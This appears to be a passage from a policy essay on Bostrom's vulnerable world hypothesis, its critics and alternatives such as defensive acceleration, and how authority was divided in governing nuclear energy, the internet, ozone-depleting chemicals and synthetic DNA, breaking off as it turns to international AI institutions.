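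The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. Three features make up the default condition:

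- **Limited policing:** states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most widely condemned acts virtually impossible.
- **Limited global governance:** no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives:** many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

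A technology could devastate such a world in four ways.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to use a weapon that could devastate civilisation | Whichever side launches its nuclear missiles first survives almost unharmed |
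| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith and trigger a hidden danger | A physics experiment starts a reaction that destroys the planet |

The hidden danger has some basis in fact. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Nine years later, they predicted that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of 6 million tonnes of conventional explosive. The actual force was 15 million tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

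Type 1 is the most direct challenge to distribution. The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies again, but the dangerous person is now malicious instead of mistaken. If one person in a million would use a weapon and a thousand people have it, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one of them would use it. If a million people have it, the chance is 63%, and if ten million do, at least one of them almost certainly would.

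The danger also depends on how much damage one success does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if a nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Experience so far is somewhat reassuring. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a huge scale. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop, but they used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. Few people want to cause a catastrophe, and most of them would fail at a difficult task. This protection disappears if a technology makes the task easy, which is the possibility the hypothesis raises.

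### Why Bostrom looks to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds each incomplete. Stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, but not those found in every kitchen. Punishment doesn't deter somebody who is willing to die. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future catastrophe would need one willing person or thousands. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

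He favours differential technological development, his term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Even if every possible technology eventually arrives, it is better for a vaccine to come before a disease than after it. But this isn't a lasting solution if destruction remains easier than protection once both kinds of technology are fully developed.

That leaves preventive policing, in which a state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious activity and officers investigate it. He calculates that this would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output in total.

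Policing doesn't stop states from using a weapon or from refusing to watch their citizens. If one person anywhere could start a deadly pandemic, a single state that refused surveillance to protect privacy would endanger everyone. He therefore argues that the world would also need global governance able to make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives not to. Both the policing and the global governance would take years to build, perhaps much longer than the time between the discovery of a dangerous technology and its use.

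He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He leaves most of the measures' disadvantages out of the calculation, so he doesn't conclude that the world should adopt them. He does warn that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and push people into conformity. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because a faction that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories.

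Bostrom proposes to safeguard surveillance by distributing control over it. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information she legitimately needed. The table of decision rules shows how hard it is to choose the number of parties that must agree. If each of five parties approves a justified urgent search 90% of the time and all must agree, they block 41% of the searches that could prevent a catastrophe. Requiring only three of the five to agree would block fewer than 1%, but a ruler who wanted to misuse the system would then have to win over three parties instead of five.

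### A world system without a world state

Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that a world system of governance would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction. They use the term for global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a union of sovereign states bound by trade, law and common institutions.

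They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

A long future therefore requires the risk to fall and stay low. They attribute much of the risk to rivalry between great powers, which can lead to war and makes governments careless. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tonnes of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 one of its biological weapons facilities accidentally released anthrax. A world system would weaken the motive for such programmes. It could also penalise countries that leave the cost of protection to others.

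The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that political unity would help much. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have roughly twenty times as much reason as the US government to prevent extinction. He thought this difference was too small if the risk is very high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit of unity is removing the rivalry that leads states to take risks they would all rather avoid. This is a good answer for arms races, where two governments may both want to stop but continue because neither trusts the other.

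The argument is less helpful against a lone attacker. Jebari and Adler think terrorism is unlikely to threaten human survival, whereas Bostrom's Type 1 assumes a technology that would let a small group devastate civilisation. They differ partly because Jebari and Adler count only extinction, a much higher threshold than Bostrom's, which is the death of 15% of humanity. If such a technology existed, peace between governments wouldn't stop someone in a private laboratory from using it.

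Jebari and Adler also discuss whether a world system would be stable, come too late or be impossible to establish, but they don't weigh the chance that it would become tyrannical. That danger depends greatly on the system's form. They describe Deudney's proposal for an institution in which several separate authorities would have to agree before weapons of mass destruction could be used. This system would centralise the rules but give each authority the power to block the weapons' use, and one faction would find it much harder to misuse than a world army under a single command. Their case for reducing rivalry supports this arrangement at least as well as it supports a world state.

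### What defence would have to achieve

Critics of Bostrom's remedies hope to make the world safe without such intense central control. Whether this is possible depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many the defences stop and how much harm one successful attack does.

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and each attempt has to get past three independent defences that each stop 90% of what reaches them, one attempt will succeed per year on average. A country can survive that if each success destroys a building, but not if one success kills billions. With five such defences, the chance that any attempt succeeds in a year falls to about 1%, which is still alarming if the harm is global.

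In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) suggests a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a rough opposite of Bostrom's. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range. Where the truth lies, he thinks, depends mainly on whether science will find "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and cheap instructions for immense destruction.

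To show how such a recipe could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain coated in a thin protective layer. Ordinary fires can't burn there, so its inhabitants might never suspect the danger. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and somebody who learned enough chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a long period without catastrophe is weak evidence that one won't happen.

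He also points out that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a virus is less dangerous to people who are already immune. This is a better reason for hope than assuming that the world is friendly, because people can change their surroundings. But they need to know roughly what to prepare for and finish preparing before an attack.

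If the world is vulnerable, Nielsen would like to develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while strongly guaranteeing people's liberties. He notes that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among people with different motives, so there is plenty of room to improve them. His proposal doesn't require a defence that works after an attack begins, but preparations must leave visible traces early enough for somebody to intervene. Building a large factory would leave such traces, while a few days' work with common laboratory equipment might not. He also thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which will make it difficult to keep the watchers independent of one another.

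Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, question who decides what counts as a catastrophe and what the world should give up to prevent one. They argue that a small and unrepresentative group dominates the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Much of the field's influential work combines the aim of maximising total well-being with hopes for technologically enhanced people and a belief that the far future matters most. Under the best-known definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much technological progress could count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

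The response to a risk can also be harmful. People who give enormous weight to future populations may accept universal surveillance more readily than those who would have to live under it. Cremer and Kemp therefore want a wider range of approaches and more democratic judgement of proposed policies. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* had similarly objected that the acceptable risk from physics experiments depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory's managers chose to consult.

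Their criticism is strong where only a few people can act. A government can put a large physics experiment before a citizens' assembly and cancel it if the public finds the risk too high. A vote would do little about a weapon that anyone could make at home, because a person willing to use it would ignore the result. The public can still decide how much privacy to give up for protection, but its decisions can limit the danger itself only if attacks are so difficult that few people are capable of them and those few have to obey.

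In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence without concentrating power, an approach he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Clean indoor air, for example, protects people against diseases that nobody has yet identified, and secure software can protect its users without a central authority. Such measures don't require anyone to find the attacker first.

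This approach works only if defences arrive in time, cost little enough for nearly everyone to adopt them, and use technology that doesn't help attackers more than defenders. Air filters easily meet the last condition. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, which is why Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected defenders before others. The approach may not work at all for nuclear weapons, since no known technology reliably protects a city from them.

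People may also fail to buy protection that is good value for society. Suppose an air filter costs a school £1,000, saves the school £600 in staff absences and saves other people £900 by preventing infections. The total benefit of £1,500 exceeds the cost, but the school would lose £400 by buying it. A subsidy of more than £400 would make the filter worth buying for the school, but someone, usually a government, would have to raise the money. Nielsen observes that both Bostrom and Buterin leave the problem of markets unsolved. He suggests taxing technologies that harm others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax".

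In his 2025 update, Buterin went beyond defence. He wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if milder measures, such as legal liability, weren't enough. One way was to build industrial AI chips that would run only if three international bodies all signed a new authorisation every week. This spreads the power to block, since any one of the three could stop the chips. It also exposes everyone to a mistaken or self-interested refusal, and it would fail if somebody could build or modify chips to run without the signatures. Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, so his support for such a switch suggests he doubted that defence would always keep up.

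The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, has promoted a more active kind of defence. *Gaming the Future*, a 2022 book from the institute by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, calls it a "multipolar active shield". Many parties would monitor one another and maintain defences against attack, instead of one world authority watching everybody.

Independent monitors can be very effective, because only one of them has to notice a plot to raise a warning. If each of five monitors has a 60% chance of detecting a plot, the chance that at least one detects it is 99%. For this to prevent a catastrophe, plots must be visible to outsiders, and the monitors must have time to respond. The defences must also be hard to turn into weapons, or each party's defences will look like a threat to the others.

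Adding monitors raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of detecting a real plot. If each of the five monitors has a 10% chance of mistaking harmless research for a weapons programme, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so. If any of them may attack the laboratory on its own suspicion, the defenders also face the unilateralist's curse. Requiring three to agree before anyone uses force would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack to 0.86%. But with the same 60% chance of detection, at least three monitors would independently recognise a real plot only 68% of the time. The shield therefore needs a rule that lets any one monitor raise the alarm and demand an inspection, after which the others can judge the evidence before they authorise force.

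## How authority was divided over nuclear energy, the internet, ozone and synthetic DNA

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, can report that a country's uranium is unaccounted for, but only the UN Security Council can order other governments to respond or authorise them to use force. People have divided these responsibilities differently for the internet, for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and for synthetic DNA. All four arrangements are old enough to have a record of who sets the rules, decides cases, monitors, enforces and holds the technology, and of what went wrong.

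### A plan for one owner of the world's uranium

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world might control them. The committee's five technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, wrote what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They expected inspection to fail if governments went on owning nuclear plants. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or, with more work, for a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess what its owners intended.

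The advisers instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any uranium mine held by a government would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need evidence of intent. The authority would also do research, since the advisers doubted that able scientists would join a body that only policed others. It would spread its plants across many countries so that no government could gain a great lead by seizing those on its own soil.

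The financier Bernard Baruch took a revised version of Acheson and Lilienthal's recommendations to the United Nations in June 1946. He added automatic punishment for violators, which went much further than they had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

The two sides also disagreed about who should go first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its stockpile only after each stage of international control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. Each government had good reason to reject the other's proposal. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while its rival still had bombs, and the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet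 Union was building.

Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan at the end of December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, as Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Department of Energy's *international control* emphasises the Soviet refusal to give up the veto, and describes the plan as dead by early 1947. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. It quotes the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. If Gromyko was right, the plan would have failed under any voting rule. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

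The failure to establish international ownership is evidence about how hard such an authority is to create, but it can't show how well one would have worked, because nobody ever tried it.

### Inspectors, suppliers and the Security Council

Governments later settled for a much looser arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons if they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under inspection.

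Governments and the companies they license own the uranium and the plants. IAEA inspectors check a country's accounts against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. They aim to detect quickly the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Either amount is roughly what a first bomb would need. If inspectors find a problem, a board of 35 governments decides whether the country has broken its agreement. The board can refer the case to the Security Council, where the five countries with a veto are also the five allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

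A separate arrangement covers nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, which agree by consensus which equipment and materials need special controls. Each government then licenses its own companies' exports.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026, and more than 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at some point. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which also protected them, and Kennedy's estimate may have been too high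 even without a treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined, but in the 1980s it hid part of a weapons programme in buildings at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors were entitled to see only what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it remains voluntary. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

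Nuclear inspections in Iran have almost stopped. The IAEA's board declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). An agreement on how to resume inspections, signed in Cairo that September, lasted ten weeks. A second war began in February 2026.

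Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where it is now. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility. The IAEA lacks the information to conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use, but this doesn't show that Iran is building a weapon.

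The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Iran has told the agency that inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Its diplomats also argue, in a note published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and that some permanent members of the Council reject the revival of older resolutions against Iran. The IAEA's director general responds that no country may suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The treaty and the inspectorate still exist, but inspectors can't enter without Iran's permission, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action.

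### Rough consensus and seven key holders

The Internet Engineering Task Force settles standards by rough consensus rather than by counting votes. A working group has to address every serious objection but need not satisfy every objector, and its chair judges whether it has done so. Under the task force's 2014 guidance, there can be rough consensus with five people in favour and a hundred against, if the five have answered every technical objection the hundred raised. A company therefore can't win just by sending more of its own staff. Anyone who thinks a chair has judged wrongly can appeal, ultimately to a separate board.

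Even a useful standard can spread slowly when adoption is voluntary. In 1995 the task force published IPv6, a new format for internet addresses, because the old format would eventually run out of addresses. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected over IPv6. Network owners who still had enough old addresses gained little by paying for the change.

A few things on the internet must be the same for every computer. If two computers had different records of who runs ".com", the same address could lead to different websites. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, has coordinated the master list of such endings, called the root zone, since 1998. It did so under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, whose officials had to approve every change to the list. Other governments disliked this, and in 2014 the department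 offered to give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a court refused a request from four US states to block the change.

Five groups now hold ICANN's board to account. They represent governments, individual users, national domain registries, other domain interests such as companies and registries, and the bodies that hand out internet addresses. They can remove the whole board if at least four groups support removal and no more than one objects. No government can block a decision alone.

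ICANN also uses a k-of-n rule to protect the cryptographic key at the top of the internet's address system. The key signs entries in the root zone so that computers can check they are genuine, and a thief who copied it could help to send people to false sites. ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven crypto officers, outside volunteers from the internet community who hold the keys to safe-deposit boxes containing smart cards. About four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites, and at least three of that site's officers must take part before the device can sign anything. ICANN's staff open the safes, cameras record the meeting, and anyone may watch it online.

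Another seven volunteers hold cards for restoring the backup, and five of them must take part if every working device is lost. This high threshold suits an operation that should almost never happen. The lower threshold must be met every few months, and it allows up to four of the other group's seven members to be absent.

This arrangement has kept working through two disruptions. In February 2020 a broken safe delayed a ceremony by several days. When the pandemic stopped travel two months later, several officers mailed their keys to ICANN and watched by video while staff produced enough signatures to last nine months instead of the usual three. This worked only because the volunteers gave up some of their physical control and relied more on the staff. The ceremony also covers only part of the system. The officers have no say over which domains exist, and an American company, Verisign, edits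 and publishes the root zone.

The system governs compatibility and unique names very well, because almost everybody loses if they break down. It does much less about harm between people whose computers can already communicate. No internet standard stops fraud, covert surveillance or a government that shuts down its own country's network. Network operators also trust much of the routing information they receive from neighbouring networks. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country but accidentally announced itself to the rest of the world as the best route to the site, which disappeared for many users for about two hours. Engineers have since introduced checks on such announcements, but each network's operator decides whether to use them.

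Courts and governments therefore handle much of the remaining governance. ICANN is subject to California law. In 2020 a private equity firm tried to buy the organisation that runs ".org", which many charities use. California's attorney general, who oversees non-profits there, urged ICANN to reject the sale, and ICANN did so two weeks later.

### One treaty for the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

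The Montreal Protocol is unusually centralised for a treaty. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrialised ones, and the new limit binds even those that voted against it. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

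Much of the rest of the work is distributed. Three panels of experts from universities, companies and governments advise on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and the available technology. With their technical advice, members can ban a chemical where substitutes exist and exempt uses where there are none, as members did for many years with asthma inhalers. Each country licenses its own imports and exports, and private companies make the chemicals.

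Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the ozone-depleting chemicals it lists with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to help pay for new equipment. The fund has received more than $4 billion since 1991, and its governing committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors helped pay to close its factories, and production there stopped in 2000.

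Every UN member state has joined the treaty, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it lists. Its scientific panel estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery takes decades because the gases already released leave the atmosphere slowly.

The best test of the monitoring came from outside the treaty's reporting system. Even if a country falsifies its returns, scientists elsewhere can detect its emissions by measuring the air. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010, but in 2018 American government scientists found that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal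 producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen close to their earlier level.

The treaty's phase-out of CFCs helped the climate overall, because CFCs also warm the planet, but some of the replacements added to warming. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and their first substitutes with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer, and the fund helped to pay for some of these conversions. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and over a century the one common in car air conditioners traps about 1,400 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

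Two small island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed controlling HFCs under the protocol in 2009. Others objected that gases harmless to ozone belonged in the climate negotiations, and several hot countries worried about the cost of air conditioning. After seven years, members adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, with different timetables for different groups of countries. It requires cuts of 80–85% by the late 2040s, which could avoid as much as 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The mistake had spread worldwide because everyone followed one set of rules, but members could use the same panels, licences and fund to correct it.

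### Companies that screen synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA online by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace voluntary screening of orders to the years that followed. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed consortia. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, which suppliers did not have to follow.

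A company that screens DNA orders compares each one with known dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Each supplier therefore monitors and decides its own cases. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, gives its members a common protocol. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that its members include major Chinese suppliers such as BGI, even though China has no national policy on screening.

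Many other suppliers don't visibly take part. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Some of the rest may screen without saying so, but researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this more to cost and a lack of national rules than to opposition. Even companies that do screen can miss things. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which nearly all of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have raised concern, from an organisation that had no actual laboratory.

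Screening DNA orders costs money and delays them, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that screens, asks Congress for binding rules because an unscrupulous rival may win the business. His company would gain from such rules, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that compliance costs could entrench large suppliers. But his account of the incentive to skip screening is plausible, and Zakaria and colleagues describe the same problem.

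The United States took a firmer approach on 5 November 2026 with a White House policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers and software instead of relying on companies' own assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

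The penalty affects only people who seek federal funding. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A future president could also change the policy, and Congress hasn't guaranteed the budget that NIST's work depends on. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall says that the rule applies only in the United States and that people can obtain dangerous pathogens without ordering DNA. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

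As of mid-November 2026, two bipartisan bills that would extend screening to private customers were still before Congress. The Senate version would have the Department of Commerce require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA manufacturers and security experts in signing an open letter that called for mandatory screening, as reported in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted before 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification.

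American rules could still affect foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They also estimate that a requirement covering the whole US market could put roughly half of global orders under screening, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. The November policy covers only part of that market, so its effect should be smaller.

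If 80% of DNA suppliers screened orders without error, a malicious buyer who picked one at random would be screened 80% of the time, but a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening entirely. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, therefore wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and also wants to keep bad actors from learning which ones might let an order through. The second aim is in tension with public accountability, because a published list of certified suppliers also helps people identify the others.

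In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) describe these goals and concede that new laboratory techniques and AI systems could make screening less robust than they had hoped. Nobody is publicly known to have used mail-order DNA in an attack, but probably few people have tried, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that screening works.

### The four cases side by side

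| Power | Nuclear energy | Internet | Ozone | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Treaty members, and 48 supplier governments for exports | Volunteer engineers for standards, ICANN for the root zone | Treaty members, by a two-thirds vote if necessary | An industry consortium, and governments in a few places |
| Deciding cases | The IAEA's board of 35 governments | Each network, or ICANN for the root zone | The members' annual meeting, with national offices for licences | Each supplier |
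| Monitoring | IAEA inspectors, and states' own intelligence services | Network operators and users | National reports, checked by scientists who measure the air | Each supplier, with NIST to test certified ones |
| Enforcing | The Security Council, or states acting on their own | Networks that refuse a connection, and national courts | Members, through trade limits and funding, and national police | Suppliers that refuse an order, and US funding agencies |
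| Holding the technology | Governments and licensed companies | Thousands of private and public networks | Chemical companies | More than 700 suppliers, and laboratories with their own machines |

No body holds all five powers in any column. The Atomic Development Authority would have come closest, but it is the only one of these arrangements that never began. Success is also not closely related to how widely authority was spread. Ozone has the most centralised rules and probably the best record, but its monitoring worked because scientists independent of the treaty could check its figures. Internet standards have no central enforcement and work nearly as well, at least for compatibility.

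The number of suppliers seems to matter more. A handful of large companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments knew whom to regulate. Few countries can make equipment for enriching uranium, so the supplier group could slow others down. Even so, a Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because there are more than 700 DNA suppliers, a rule has to cover far more companies before a determined buyer runs out of alternatives.

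Monitoring was easiest where outsiders could measure something without permission. CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. Producing enriched uranium requires mines and industrial plants, which satellites can often spot, but only an inspector on the ground can measure how much uranium a plant has enriched. Usually only the buyer and the supplier can see an order for synthetic DNA.

Substitutes made restrictions easier to accept. DuPont opposed strict limits on CFCs for years, but supported an international agreement in 1986, when it expected to sell alternatives. For South Korea and Taiwan, American protection was a partial substitute for nuclear weapons. North Korea's rulers had no comparable offer they trusted. Legitimate customers for synthetic DNA don't need a substitute, because screening lets them keep buying what they already use.

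The internet succeeded more because its participants shared an interest in it than because of any penalty. In the other three cases, some participants gained by breaking the rules, so penalties mattered more. The prospect of losing access to trade in CFCs persuaded nearly every government to comply, but sanctions didn't stop North Korea, whose leaders valued the bomb more than trade. A university that depends on federal grants will take the American policy on synthetic DNA seriously, whereas a private company without federal grants can ignore it.

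Four cases are too few to show which of these five features led to success. Each feature is either largely present or largely absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four of them. The ozone treaty had all five features, so it doesn't show whether a treaty with only three would have succeeded. The cases also have different standards of success. The ozone layer recovers gradually even if a few factories cheat, but a single nuclear explosion in a city would immediately change most people's view of the non-proliferation system, even though its design would be the same.

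The United States had influence in all four cases, which the table leaves out. It used its alliances to discourage other countries from building nuclear bombs, oversaw the internet's root zone for its first decades, pressed for limits on CFCs, and buys more synthetic DNA than any other country. If this influence explains much of what worked, the same division of authority might do considerably worse without a country able and willing to play that role.

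## One international AI institution or many

In November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. The United States pressed for limits on CFCs and oversaw the internet's root zone, but given this opposition it is unlikely to sponsor a strong international AI agency soon. Governments have instead created many bodies whose members and tasks overlap. Some scholars want to bring this work under one authority, while others think the variety is an advantage.

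### Overlapping institutions without a ranking

Plant breeders faced a similar situation. In 1983 members of the UN's food agency declared the genetic material of plants a heritage of mankind that should be freely available. In 1992 the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's sovereign rights over the genetic resources on its territory. Two years later, an agreement attached to the new World Trade Organization (WTO) required members to protect new plant varieties with patents or a similar system. If a company wanted to breed from a Peruvian potato, it could cite the 1983 declaration to claim free access while Peru cited the 1992 convention to refuse, and no higher body could decide which took precedence.

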